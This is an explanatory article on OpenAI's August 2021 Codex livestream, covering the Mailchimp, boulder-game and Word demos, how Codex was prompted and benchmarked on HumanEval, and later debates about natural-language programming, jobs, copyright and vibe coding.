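# The OpenAI Codex launch livestream of August 2021

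## What the livestream showed

On 10 August 2021 OpenAI broadcast a live demonstration of Codex, an AI model that turned instructions in plain English into working programs. The presenters used it to email their viewers, build a small browser game and edit a Microsoft Word document by voice.

Codex was a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The user supplies some text (the prompt) and the model continues it. A model's context is the most text it can take into account at once. Codex descended from GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 mostly wrote prose, though people soon got it to write a little code. According to OpenAI (2021), Codex's training data contained ordinary language and billions of lines of public source code, some of it from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Codex was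 best at Python, and its context could hold 14 kilobytes of Python code, compared with 4 kilobytes for GPT-3.

OpenAI and GitHub had already launched GitHub Copilot in June, which used an earlier version of Codex to suggest the next lines of code as a programmer typed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's new Codex neural network writes software in response to text prompts* (2021) pointed out that Copilot did not take requests in ordinary English the way the new version did.

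On the day of the broadcast, OpenAI opened access to the new version through an API, an interface through which one program sends commands to another, so that other companies could build Codex into their own software. VentureBeat (2021) reported that the API was in private beta, a test release to selected users, and would be free for an initial period. The programmer and blogger Willison noted in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that Codex had been free for over a year when OpenAI withdrew it in March 2023, with three days' notice.

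### "Hello World", by web page and by email

OpenAI announced the broadcast on Twitter the day before and streamed it on Twitch. In the OpenAI forum thread *When is OpenAI Codex coming to GPT-3 API and Playground?*, one developer wondered why the company was holding an event instead of just letting people try the model through the API.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, gave the demonstration, according to *Here's How OpenAI Codex Will Revolutionize Programming (and the World)*, a viewer's review that Towards Data Science published the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI's system for translating plain English into code looks impressive* (2021) also quotes both men. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the work on Codex, signed the launch post with Brockman.

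The reviewer wrote mostly about what worked. Video Highlight's *OpenAI Codex Live Demo*, a machine-made summary of the recording, gives the fullest account of what didn't. It needs to be read with some care because it describes the game inconsistently, with the player dodging boulders in one place and climbing them in another.

The first demonstration lasted about ten minutes, going by the chapter times on the recording. The presenters began with a program that prints "Hello World", the traditional first exercise in any programming language. They typed the request in English, Codex wrote the Python, and the greeting appeared below the text box. According to Video Highlight, they then asked for the greeting to be printed five times, with empathy, and the result was passable but fell short of what they wanted. They looked at the code and showed how to replace a multiplication with a loop, a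 fix that only someone who could read Python would have spotted. In Python, multiplying a piece of text by five repeats the text five times, while a loop runs the print command five separate times.

The review has a different opening, in which the request "Now say it with feeling!" adds exclamation marks. That exchange probably comes from one of the short recordings on OpenAI's launch page. ZDNet's *OpenAI says 'Hello, World!' with private beta for Codex code generation tool* also took it from there. The reviewer drew on the page as well as the broadcast.

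Codex next wrote Python code that produced a web page with the same greeting, and then code for a small web server so that the presenters could open the page in a browser.

The presenters invited viewers to sign up at a web address so that Codex could email them through Mailchimp, a bulk email service. To show Codex how to use Mailchimp, they pasted a few lines of documentation into the prompt. The lines introduced a new method, `codex_chimp.send`, which takes a subject and a body and sends a Mailchimp email. The presenters put their requests around this documentation. One was "Look up the current Bitcoin price, and save it to a variable." Another asked Codex to email everyone the greeting and the price.

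Video Highlight gives the number of emails as 1,472, a figure nobody else seems to have reported. But the Towards Data Science reviewer received one of the emails a few seconds later, which is good evidence that the code ran and sent real mail.

OpenAI's staff had done much of the work behind the short command in advance. They had prepared a wrapper, a small program around Mailchimp's own API, with the account's secret key already in it. Since the command takes only a subject and a body, the wrapper must also have defined who "everyone" was. Codex only had to fetch a price, compose a message and call one command correctly. The command was presumably new to Codex, since OpenAI had made the wrapper itself, but three lines of description were enough for it to use the command. This was probably the most informative part of the first ten minutes, because the same method works for any software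 with an API.

### How an English sentence became running code

According to Video Highlight, the presenters described Codex as a large neural network trained to autocomplete code. Getting such a model to follow instructions requires a suitable prompt. The presenters said their prompt contained one example of an instruction with its code when they worked in Python, and two when they worked in JavaScript.

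Scott Logic's *How the OpenAI Codex JavaScript Sandbox works* (2021) shows two such examples. A developer at the software consultancy found them by inspecting the messages that OpenAI's JavaScript tool for beta users sent to the API in September 2021. A user on OpenAI's forum posted the same text in the thread *Getting same results as codex javascript sandox?*. The tool on the broadcast may have had different settings, but the number of examples matches.

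The user of this tool saw three windows, as PC Gamer's *This AI tries to code whatever you tell it to, even videogames* described it: one for typing commands, one for the code, and one for whatever the code did. Take an instruction from the game, "Now make it controllable with the left and right arrow keys." By that point the presenters had put a picture of a person on the page. If their tool worked like the one that Scott Logic examined, the text that reached Codex ran in this order:

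1. An opening comment, hidden from the user, about a blank web page that pieces of JavaScript will modify step by step.
2. Two example pairs, also hidden. In one, an instruction to add "Hello World" comes with three lines of code that do so. In the other, an instruction to clear the page comes with the code for that.
3. Everything the presenters had asked for so far, each request followed by the code that Codex had written for it: code to load the picture, resize it and place it near the bottom of the screen.
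4. The new request, with the label "Command" in front of it like all the others, and nothing after it.

Codex continued the text. Several earlier commands each had JavaScript below them, so more JavaScript was the most likely text to follow the new command. The word "it" could refer to few things, because the code so far dealt with a single picture. Codex wrote code that moved the picture 10 pixels left or right when someone pressed the matching key. The presenters had not specified a distance.

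After finishing the code, the model could go on to generate the user's next command, so the tool ends the reply as soon as the "Command" label appears again. The tool then runs the new code in the page, and the figure starts to respond to the keys. The request and its code stay in the prompt for the next round.

Codex worked from the text alone and never saw the game. Scott Logic found a quirk that shows this. The tool gives Codex the two hidden examples but doesn't run them. If a user's first instruction is to change the text "hello world" to "hello chris", Codex writes code to edit the greeting from the hidden example. That greeting isn't on the page, so the browser reports an error.

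Each round also made the prompt longer. Codex had a limit of 4,096 tokens, the fragments of words and code that a language model reads and writes, compared with 2,048 for GPT-3. The hidden examples, the whole history and the new reply all had to fit within that limit. Codex also used fewer tokens for the blank spaces in code, which is probably why OpenAI put its capacity for Python at "over 3x" GPT-3's in kilobytes, though the token limit had only doubled. A small game fit, but a large program would have become too long for the prompt to include its beginning.

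### The boulder game

The game took about twelve minutes. Before typing anything, the presenters had decided that a person at the bottom of the screen would run left and right to dodge a falling boulder. They used a silhouette instead of a photograph because the boulder would crush the person shown. Video Highlight reports that they gave the figure's size (100 pixels) and position in pixels, much as a programmer would in code. Other instructions were looser. When the picture of the boulder came up too large, they typed "make it small", and Codex reduced it to a size that suited the game.

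The presenters found faults when they tried out the half-built game, and they had to identify each one themselves because Codex could not see the screen. The figure could leave the screen, so they asked for a constant check that would put it back. The picture also flickered. The presenters used their programming knowledge to connect this with the page's scroll bars and asked Codex to disable them.

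Codex failed most plainly on its first attempt to make the boulder fall, hit the ground and reappear at the top. One of the presenters suggested trying again, since a wrong answer did no harm, and the boulder fell after they changed the instruction. The Towards Data Science reviewer left out the failed attempt and gave only wording that worked: an instruction to put the boulder at the top in a random place, and then "Now have it fall from the sky, and wrap around."

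Whether retrying the same request helps depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Above zero, the same prompt can produce different code each time, as the blog iter.ca warned readers about its own Codex samples. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same request with the same history should produce the same mistake. Scott Logic found that the beta tool set the temperature to zero. If the livestream used that setting too, the rewording fixed the boulder, and repeating the original request would not have helped.

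The presenters also defined a losing screen, which would replace everything on display with a message that the player got squashed and some words of encouragement. They then had to connect the pieces so that this screen appeared when the player lost. The finished game ran on air, and the losing player saw the message.

In its launch post, OpenAI split programming into two activities, breaking a problem into simpler ones and mapping those onto existing code, and claimed that Codex was best at the second. The game fits that description well. The presenters knew that a game about dodging a boulder needs a figure, controls, an edge, an obstacle, a way to lose and something to connect them. They asked for these one at a time, in an order that let them check each before going on. Codex wrote the JavaScript and made a few small choices that the presenters had left open.

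### Talking to Microsoft Word

For the last demonstration, the presenters moved on from the browser game and gave commands to an existing program. Brockman explained the point by comparing Codex with GPT-3, in remarks quoted by The Next Web. He said GPT-3 responds with text, so its only effect is in the user's mind, whereas Codex "can actually act in the computer world on your behalf."

Microsoft Word has a JavaScript API that lets a program read and change a document. The presenters added speech recognition, which turned a spoken request into text. Codex received this text as it would a typed request and turned it into JavaScript that called Word's API. Word then carried out the calls, and the document changed on screen.

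Video Highlight lists two of the requests: remove the spaces at the start of the lines, and make every fifth line bold. The second better shows what the arrangement offers, because Word has no button for selecting every fifth line, but a few lines of code can find them by counting.

As with Mailchimp, OpenAI's staff had adapted Word's API reference documentation for Codex before the livestream. They had chosen the commands Codex would need and described them briefly. Without such a summary, documentation could take up too much of the prompt. In the forum thread *Adding an API to Codex*, a developer who wanted to build a voice assistant reported that pasting in the documentation used too many tokens for the model to keep the earlier conversation as well.

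The presenters closed with an invitation to join the waiting list and to enter a programming contest that Thursday.

### Rehearsals and recordings

The livestream on 10 August followed a routine the presenters had already used in earlier previews, with a different ending. Levy's 2021 WIRED column, *OpenAI Is Making Coding As Easy As Talking to a Smart Speaker*, describes a private preview at OpenAI's office some weeks before. Brockman and Zaremba had Codex display some text, make a web page and put it online, and then they built a game, that time with helicopters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said during the session that a task Codex did in seconds would have taken him half an hour when he was a programmer. Axios' *OpenAI's Codex turns written language into computer code* reports another preview, held online, in which Brockman had Codex print text, add feeling to it and send it to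 a phone as a text message.

OpenAI also put recorded videos on the launch page, and these are easy to confuse with the livestream. A forum member counted eight of them in the thread *Thoughts on Codex*. In one, Codex reformats the poem "Jabberwocky". In another, it builds a spaceship game. PC Gamer called the spaceship video a live demo with "zero intervention required" but suspected that OpenAI had chosen material that suited the model. The livestream is better evidence than these recordings because the audience saw some of the failures and what it took to fix them.

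The most useful evidence of how Codex handled unscripted instructions comes from a private preview for The Verge. Brockman and Zaremba built a game with a silhouette controlled by the arrow keys, using nearly the same words as on the broadcast. The figure kept disappearing off the screen, so Brockman told Codex to check constantly and put it back. This worked, and he and Sutskever would use the same fix on air. The reporter, who was not a programmer, then suggested "Make sure the person can't exit the page." That instruction also kept the figure on the page but squashed it flat, and neither Brockman nor Zaremba could explain why. Brockman needed a few more tries to find a wording that preserved the figure's shape.

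## How well Codex did when tested

OpenAI picked the tasks for the livestream, and the presenters had already gone through much the same routine with journalists. The emails arrived and the game ran, which showed that Codex could do these tasks but not how often it would succeed. A model that gets nine requests in ten right and one that gets three in ten right could both produce the same broadcast, as long as the second model's makers spent more time looking for requests that worked. To measure a success rate, testers have to choose the tasks without knowing how the model will do on them, and then count the failures too.

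OpenAI's researchers tested several early versions of Codex on Python problems a month before the broadcast (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). The version on the livestream was developed from these, so it may have done somewhat better.

### HumanEval and pass@k

The main test, HumanEval, has 164 short problems. Each one gives the model the name and inputs of a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) and an English description of what it should do. The model writes the rest. Problems have an average of 7.7 automated tests each, and the code counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

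The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public Python code on GitHub, which included solutions to many existing contest problems. OpenAI was still testing its own model on problems it had written, but it published the problems so that others could repeat the test.

The problems vary a lot in difficulty. The largest Codex model succeeded 90% of the time at writing code to add 1 to every number in a list, and 17% of the time at writing code to sum the odd numbers in a list's even positions. Given code that scrambles a text in groups of three characters, it wrote working code to unscramble the text 0.5% of the time.

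The score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k programs written for a problem passes all its tests. For each problem, the researchers had the model write n programs and counted the number c that passed. They then calculated:

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, drawn at random from the n, all fail.

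Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. Its pass@1 is 30%. Of the 45 possible pairs of programs, 21 contain two failures, so its pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. If all 10 of its programs fail on a second problem, its pass@2 for that problem is zero, and its average pass@2 over the two problems is about 27%. Chen and colleagues used 200 programs per problem.

With one attempt at each problem, GPT-3 solved 0% and Codex solved 28.8%. Codex-S, a version that OpenAI had trained further on correct, self-contained functions, solved 37.7%. GPT-J, another language model trained partly on code, solved about 11%. Training on code seems to have mattered much more than starting from GPT-3, which, to the researchers' surprise, made the training faster but did not improve the result.

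Scores rose steeply with more attempts. Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems when it generated 100 programs for each. Chen and colleagues give two figures for the ordinary Codex with the same number of attempts, 70.2% in their summary and 72.3% in their table of results. Even on the unscrambling problem, where a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have about a 39% chance of producing at least one correct program.

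Someone still has to find the correct program among the hundred. HumanEval's tests do this automatically, but a person asking for new code usually has no such tests. When the researchers instead chose the program that Codex-S gave the highest average probability per token, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems. The livestream presenters could check their code more easily because they could see at once whether the boulder fell.

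### What the 37 percent in the press meant

OpenAI's launch post gave no success rate, only a warning that "results may vary". The New York Times article *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code* (2021) reported OpenAI's estimate that Codex "produces the right code 37 percent of the time".

The 37% figure is probably a HumanEval score. It matches the 37.7% of Codex-S with the decimal dropped, though it could also come from a later version on the same test. HumanEval contains only short Python functions with precise descriptions, and OpenAI had trained Codex-S further on similar problems, so the score doesn't mean that Codex would carry out 37% of whatever people asked of it. Someone using Codex might ask for something much easier, such as a smaller picture of a boulder, or much harder or vaguer. They could also look at the result and try again, which a single-attempt score doesn't account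 for.

Codex's success rate depended heavily on the kind of problem. Chen and colleagues also tested it on APPS, a collection of coding-contest problems that mostly ask for a whole program instead of one function. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems, 0.14% of the interview-level problems and 0.02% of the competition-level problems. The settings were not the best for single attempts, but that can't explain most of the gap between the two tests.

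### Requests with several steps

Chen and colleagues also tested requests that contain several steps. They wrote 13 simple operations on a piece of text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character, and chained them into longer and longer descriptions. With each added operation, Codex's pass rate fell by a factor of roughly two to three. They point out that a human programmer who can write two such steps in a row can generally write ten.

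If each added step divides the pass rate by two to three, Codex succeeds on a four-step request between 1/8 and 1/27 as often as on a one-step request.

This means that asking for one thing at a time takes far fewer attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that Codex gets a one-step request right half the time and that each retry is independent. Someone who makes four separate requests, and repeats each until it works, needs eight attempts on average. A single request for all four steps would need 16 to 54 attempts on average, and after each failure the user would have to work out which steps had gone wrong.

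That result is probably one reason the presenters built the boulder game one instruction at a time. Brockman, Sutskever and Zaremba all co-wrote the paper, so they would have known the result. The earlier instructions in the game's prompt already had their code, so Codex only had to write the newest step. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment used text operations in Python and the game used JavaScript on a web page. Being able to check each change was another good reason to work in small steps.

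Codex also made mistakes about which operation applied to which variable (a named value in a program). In one example, the request was to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of the four numbers. Codex's code did not subtract anything from w or multiply all four numbers together.

Another experiment is relevant to keeping all the earlier code in the prompt. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap was wider for larger models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training, in which the model learns to continue code in the style of what came before, and buggy code tends to come with more buggy code. If the same holds for a tool like the one on the livestream, an unnoticed bug could make the later steps worse.

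### The Codex Challenge

On 12 August, two days after the livestream, OpenAI held the programming contest that the presenters had advertised on air. Contestants all received the same five Python problems and could use Codex to help write their solutions. Solutions had to pass hidden tests, and the ranking depended on time.

*Open AI Codex Challenge* (2021), by a participant who came 463rd, lists the problems. The first was to find the number of days between the earliest and latest entries in a table. Others were to count the line additions and deletions needed to turn one file into another, to decode a compressed message, and to list everything a Python program imports. For the imports problem, the participant gave Codex a one-sentence instruction, and the resulting code passed.

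OpenAI's servers couldn't cope with the number of entrants. One participant waited 10 to 15 minutes for Codex to respond, though overly complicated instructions may have been partly to blame. The software company Serokell also entered a team, and reports in *Open AI Codex Challenge Seen By the Participants* that the leaderboard ranked people by when they finished, not how long they had worked, so anyone who started late ranked low. In *How good is Codex?*, a post on the iter.ca blog, Smitop reports coming 75th and credits this mostly to working out the best times to reload the page.

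OpenAI entered Codex as a contestant. According to *openai codex first impressions*, a participant's post on the forum LessWrong, Codex came 96th, and about 830 entrants solved all five problems. The post seems to be the only source for that placing. The participant spent 50 minutes on the first problem because of the server trouble and agreed with commenters that this could have badly skewed the ranking.

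Even if the placing is right, it's hard to conclude much from it, because OpenAI didn't reveal how its entry worked, including how many programs Codex could write for each problem before one passed. Allowing a hundred attempts per problem instead of one doubled Codex-S's score on HumanEval. The contest suggests that Codex could solve five fairly simple problems when tests were available to confirm its answers, but it is much weaker evidence that Codex was faster than most of the human entrants.

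### Bugs and security holes

OpenAI gave Smitop access to Codex after the contest. The resulting post contains worked examples, with the prompt and settings for each. It gives no overall success rate, so it is more useful for seeing what Codex's mistakes looked like than for judging how often it made them.

Many of Codex's mistakes were easy to miss. Smitop asked for a script that would count the files in a folder and append the count to an existing file. Codex's script replaced the file's contents instead, because it used `>` where it needed `>>`. When Smitop changed the wording of the request slightly, Codex wrote a correct script. Smitop had set the temperature to zero both times, so the difference came from the new wording, not chance. When asked for the nth Mersenne prime (a prime that is one less than a power of two), Codex wrote code for the nth ordinary prime. That code also relied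 on a function for recognising primes that Codex hadn't written. In a similar example, Codex supplied the missing function once Smitop typed its first line.

Participants disagreed about how often Codex made simpler mistakes. Serokell's team complained of frequent syntax errors, such as missing brackets, which stop a program from running. Smitop found that Codex very rarely made them. Neither counted the errors, and contest conditions may explain some of the difference.

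In one of Smitop's examples, Codex wrote code for a website that stores a visitor's name in a database. The code pasted the name directly into the database command, so a visitor could type in a command instead of a name and the database might run it. This is called SQL injection, and it is one of the best-known security holes on the web. When Smitop added the word "safely" to the request, Codex wrote code that sent the name separately from the command, which closes the hole. A second, less serious hole remained in both versions. Smitop's explanation for the unsafe default was that much of the code on GitHub is insecure too.

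Someone who has never heard of SQL injection wouldn't know to ask for safe code. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* describes a later study in which beginners using AI coding tools consistently wrote code with particular weaknesses, including SQL injection, and were more likely than those without them to believe that their code was secure. The article gives no figures for these findings and does not identify the tools as Codex, so it supports the concern without showing how often Codex's code was unsafe.

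### Codex takes two programming exams

The same article summarises an experiment its authors ran in September 2021, a few weeks after OpenAI opened the API. They gave Codex every question from two introductory Python exams, word for word, and checked its answers with the tests used to grade the students. The questions ranged from adding up simulated dice rolls to sorting and searching tables of data.

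Codex scored 78.5% on the first exam and 78.0% on the second. Among the 71 students who took both exams in 2020, it would have ranked 17th.

These scores are much higher than 28.8% or 37.7%, but they come from a different kind of test. The questions came from a first programming course, and the grading deducted marks for wrong submissions instead of allowing only one attempt. The researchers also corrected trivial formatting errors by hand, such as a missing comma, reasoning that a student using Codex would do the same. Chen and colleagues had expected a strong student at the end of an introductory course to beat Codex on HumanEval. The exam ranking is consistent with that, since 16 students did better than Codex.

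Codex did badly on questions that banned a particular Python feature, because it often used the feature anyway. It also had trouble drawing patterns with text characters when it had to infer the rules from examples.

The researchers then gave Codex seven versions of the "Rainfall problem", a classic exercise that asks for the average of a collection of numbers. They had Codex solve each version 50 times and ran each of the 350 programs through 10 tests. The average score was close to 50%. Codex often overlooked the case where there are no valid numbers to average, much as it had missed details in Smitop's examples.

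In July 2023, another group repeated the experiment with GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, which scored 99.5% and 94.4% on the two exams. By 2026, an OpenAI model had beaten top human programmers at a world coding competition, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

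## The claim that people could program in English, and how it was received

OpenAI presented Codex as an early step towards natural-language programming, which means telling a computer what to do in ordinary language instead of a programming language. Programmers had argued about that idea for decades, and many reactions to Codex repeated earlier arguments.

### OpenAI's case

Altman made the boldest version of the claim. The Next Web quotes him as saying that people want to tell a computer what to do and have it done, and that programming languages are "an artifact of computers not being able to actually understand us". If that's right, people had to learn languages like Python and JavaScript only because computers couldn't process instructions in English, and a good enough model would make learning them unnecessary. Altman called Codex a rudimentary version of what was possible.

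Brockman extended the claim to existing software by contrasting GPT-3, which only returns text, with Codex, which can carry out actions on a computer. OpenAI told The Verge that it had tried using Codex to control Spotify and Google Calendar, as well as Word.

The launch post was more modest. It said programmers would break a problem down and Codex would map the pieces to existing code, which OpenAI described as "probably the least fun part of programming (and the highest barrier to entry)". That description contains two promises. One is that programmers will work faster, and Brockman told The Verge that Codex was "a tool to multiply programmers". The other is that people who can't program will be able to start. Brockman made that case to Axios, which concluded that ordinary people might one day code without learning how. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other, since a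 tool can save programmers hours and still leave beginners unable to fix their first bug.

Brockman also wrote an op-ed for the launch, *No-code is code*, with Hadi Partovi, the head of Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools. The op-ed places Codex in a long line of inventions that made programming easier. People programmed the first computers with switches or punch cards, and later typed numbers on a keyboard. Then Grace Hopper invented the modern compiler, which translates a programming language into instructions the machine can run. Languages from Fortran to Python brought code closer to human language, and the op-ed presents Codex as the next step. The title refers to "no-code" products, which let people build software with visual tools. Brockman and Partovi argue that using these products is programming too, as is writing a spreadsheet formula.

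Easier ways of programming have replaced harder ones several times. But a compiler follows fixed rules, so a programmer can learn exactly what each line will do, and Codex had no such rules. Some programmers who watched the demonstration thought of it as a very high-level language with an undocumented syntax. In Smitop's database example, which fits that description, adding the word "safely" to the request closed a security hole, but no manual could have told a user that it would.

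Brockman and Partovi did not expect people to stop learning to code. They wrote that Codex "doesn't replace the need for a programmer to understand code", which is hard to reconcile with Altman's hope of doing without programming languages.

### Whether English is precise enough

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known case against natural-language programming in the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He accepted that a machine that understood English would do more of the work, but doubted that people would therefore do less. He argued that communicating is also work, and that changing how people and machines communicate can add work for both.

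In the essay, Dijkstra mainly argued that a formal text has to follow only a few simple rules, and that these rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are very hard to avoid in ordinary language. His example was mathematics, which he said stalled while people wrote it in words and advanced once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole gave it symbols. He argued that English feels natural because it makes it easy to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

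Dijkstra also credited programming languages with turning many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers. People who use Codex could lose some of that benefit. The script that Smitop received overwrote a file instead of adding to it, but it was valid code, so the mistake would not have caused an error message.

Programmers made similar points about Codex in September 2021, in the comments on Slashdot's *Can a Code-Writing AI Be Good News For Humans?*. One imagined asking for a database to keep track of a complicated set of equipment, and remarked that defining the problem would be 90% of solving it. Another said that if you specify a task in full detail, you have already written the program, but if you give only an outline, the AI has to fill in the rest, and the result will need changes to meet requirements you never mentioned.

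The Slashdot discussion was about the New York Times article that reported the 37% figure. In it, Metz (2021) describes how Tom Smith, a programmer who runs an AI start-up, gave Codex a "job interview" using coding questions that technology companies ask applicants. Smith asked for a program to replace the spaces in a sentence with dashes, and another to identify invalid US ZIP codes. Codex wrote both immediately, and Smith found it "spooky to watch". The Slashdot commenters were less impressed. Replacing spaces takes one line in many languages, and solutions to common interview questions were probably in Codex's training data.

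One commenter argued that checking ZIP codes is really hard, because someone first has to decide what "valid" means. Does the program need to handle other countries? Should it accept a code that the postal service retired last year? Should it correct a bad code or just reject it? Smith's request, as Metz reports it, doesn't answer any of these questions, but Codex's program must have either accepted retired codes or not, whether or not Smith had thought about them.

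Another commenter suggested giving the AI a set of tests and letting it write code until everything passed. A programmer replied that the tests would then have to be perfect, because the AI could get any untested condition wrong. The programmer estimated that code usually took five minutes to write and its tests took two hours.

The best answer to these objections is that nobody has to get the description right the first time. Customers rarely give human programmers a complete specification either. They look at what they got, explain what they wanted, and the programmer changes it. The livestream presenters did the same with Codex. "Make it small" is a vague specification, but it took seconds to try, and the presenters could see whether they liked the result. A lot of the imprecision in ordinary requests is harmless for this reason. In the preview for The Verge, after Brockman found a wording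 that didn't squash the figure, he said the user had to "think a little about what's going on but not super deeply".

Dijkstra imagined people using only their native language to communicate with computers, but Codex turned English into Python or JavaScript, which a programmer could still read and correct. His objection therefore applies more strongly to people who can't read code.

Those people have to rely on what they can see. Everything that went wrong in the boulder game was visible on the screen, but a security hole or an overwritten file may not be. *The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, a post that answers common objections to Codex, says that if a mistake is silly "then fixing it is trivial". That was true of Smitop's script, which needed one extra character, but someone had to notice the mistake first.

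The Verge's reporter, who was not a programmer, came to a similar view. The reporter wrote that Codex was more accessible than any programming language but took patience and some trial and error, and wouldn't turn beginners into experts overnight. The reporter also called the Word demonstration "extremely fluid" but questioned how well it would work outside a prepared demo.

Programmers were still arguing about Dijkstra's essay in April 2025, when nimbleplum40 (2025) posted it on the forum Hacker News. One commenter thought that the essay had been right about SQL, a database language meant to resemble English so that business people could use it, but that the argument "isn't as clear cut" now that language models exist.

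### Programmers' jobs

The Next Web called Codex impressive and "slightly scary", and reported that some programmers feared for their jobs while others looked forward to handing over their tedious tasks. A month earlier, its article *Don't mistake OpenAI Codex for a programmer* (2021) had described Codex as a powerful tool that wouldn't take programmers' jobs. After using the model for several weeks, Smith agreed. He thought it would make programmers more productive and might teach beginners how to write simple code.

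Brockman and Partovi wrote that both the amount of code and the number of coders would increase. Brockman told The Verge that Codex could help with the shortage of programmers in the United States, and told The New York Times that AI was "replacing no jobs" but taking the drudge work out of all of them.

In the op-ed's prediction, Brockman and Partovi count anyone who writes a spreadsheet formula as a coder. By that definition, the number of coders could go up a great deal even if fewer people had programming jobs.

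A Slashdot commenter explained how this could happen without Codex replacing any single programmer: "your productivity will replace the need to keep your coworkers." Others answered with the Jevons paradox, the observation that when people use a resource more efficiently, they often use more of it overall. Cheaper software could lead companies to order so much more of it that they need extra programmers. One commenter compared this to the car industry, which put people who worked with horses out of a job but created many new jobs.

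Both outcomes are possible, and which one happens depends on how much more software people want. Suppose a tool lets every programmer produce twice as much. If customers then want 50% more software, companies need 25% fewer programmers. If customers want three times as much software, companies need 50% more programmers. Neither the demonstration nor HumanEval could measure the demand for software.

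Some programmers might find less work even if the industry grew. One commenter thought Codex would write the kind of code they might otherwise hire someone for, though it would not do their own engineering work. Fewer such hires would mostly affect people early in their careers.

People also disagreed about how much time Codex could save. One programmer on Slashdot described a typical job in which the customer takes a day to write a page of requirements and two weeks to answer questions about it. Writing the code takes an hour or two, and testing takes another two weeks. The numbers may be exaggerated, but in a job like that, a tool that writes code instantly would hardly change the delivery date.

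### Using other people's code

OpenAI trained Codex on public code, and The Verge reported that many programmers thought the company was profiting unfairly from their work. They had shared their code to help other people, and Copilot sometimes suggested pieces of it without saying where it came from.

OpenAI's legal defence was fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that allows some uses of protected work without the owner's permission. Brockman also told The Verge that the debate was necessary, that OpenAI would listen to feedback, and that the net effect would be "a lot of value for the ecosystem". A programmer could agree that the net effect would be good and still want credit or payment.

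A group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over credit for their code. Many open-source licences allow anyone to reuse code as long as copies include the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word without this information, and relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids people to remove or alter it.

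A federal appeals court rejected that claim in September 2026. Writing for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers had the right to sue because they faced a substantial risk of harm. But he wrote that Copilot and Codex created new works that had never contained the authors' details, rather than removing anything from an existing copy. The judges declined to consider a separate theory about the code that went into the models because the programmers had forfeited it.

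Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case and argued that the law did not create a new right to attribution. The appeal was about a different part of the law from fair use, so the decision does not settle whether training on the code was fair use. The programmers' complaint also includes two claims for breach of contract.

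### From Codex to vibe coding

By May 2022, developers had built 70 applications on Codex, according to OpenAI (2022). Ten months later the company withdrew it. In an email that a customer posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI said it was doing so because the newer GPT-3.5 models had become good at coding. It told customers to switch to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a general-purpose model. OpenAI therefore seems to have withdrawn Codex because more general models could do the same job, not because the idea of programming in English had failed.

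The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports that some users objected to the short notice and that OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to researchers. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* criticises this arrangement because researchers had to apply, OpenAI chose whom to admit, and access would last only for an unspecified "limited period of time". If researchers repeat an old experiment on a newer model and get a different result, they can't tell whether the original study was wrong or the models simply differ.

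The idea of programming in English later became popular as "vibe coding", a term that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, coined in February 2025 for building software by describing it to an AI, with little attention to the code. Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence* says that AI coding was by then catching on among people who weren't programmers.

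In May 2025 OpenAI reused the Codex name for a new product, the Codex agent. Brockman opened the launch video, *Future of Software Engineering with Codex*, by saying that the 2021 model was the company's first real demonstration of "what we would now call Vibe coding". A few minutes later, a colleague described the early Codex models as "little more than a smart autocomplete".

The boulder game partly supports Brockman's description. The presenters said what they wanted and mostly judged the result by playing with it. But they needed to know programming to fix the repeated greeting and the flickering picture. Someone vibe coding in 2025 could often leave that kind of problem to the AI.

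The Codex agent works on a copy of a whole software project, on its own computer in the cloud. At the agent's launch, the presenters gave it a bug report about a command that failed when file names contained special characters. The agent wrote a small script to reproduce the error, changed the code, wrote a test and ran it. It could do much of the checking itself, though it didn't always succeed, whereas in 2021 the presenters had to do all of it for Codex. In another task at the agent's launch, its test failed, possibly because of missing software, and it reported the failure.

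Better checking doesn't fully answer the Slashdot commenters, because a test can only show that the code does what the test's writer had in mind. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an interview with two of the agent's developers, mentions that users often couldn't specify a complex task precisely in advance. To address this, the developers had the agent propose a plan for the user to approve before it started. Users still correct the system through dialogue, as in 2021, but the dialogue now starts before any code is written.

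### Programming in English in 2026

By early 2026, some of the world's best-known programmers had stopped writing code by hand. Karpathy wrote in January that he was "mostly programming in English now". *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AI generated 70% to 90% of the code at Anthropic. A co-chief executive of Spotify said that its best developers had not written a line of code since December. Anthropic has an interest in such figures because it makes the coding tool Claude Code, and Spotify's statement covers only its best developers, so neither gives the share for the whole industry. But they do show that experienced programmers could build and maintain commercial software mainly by giving instructions.

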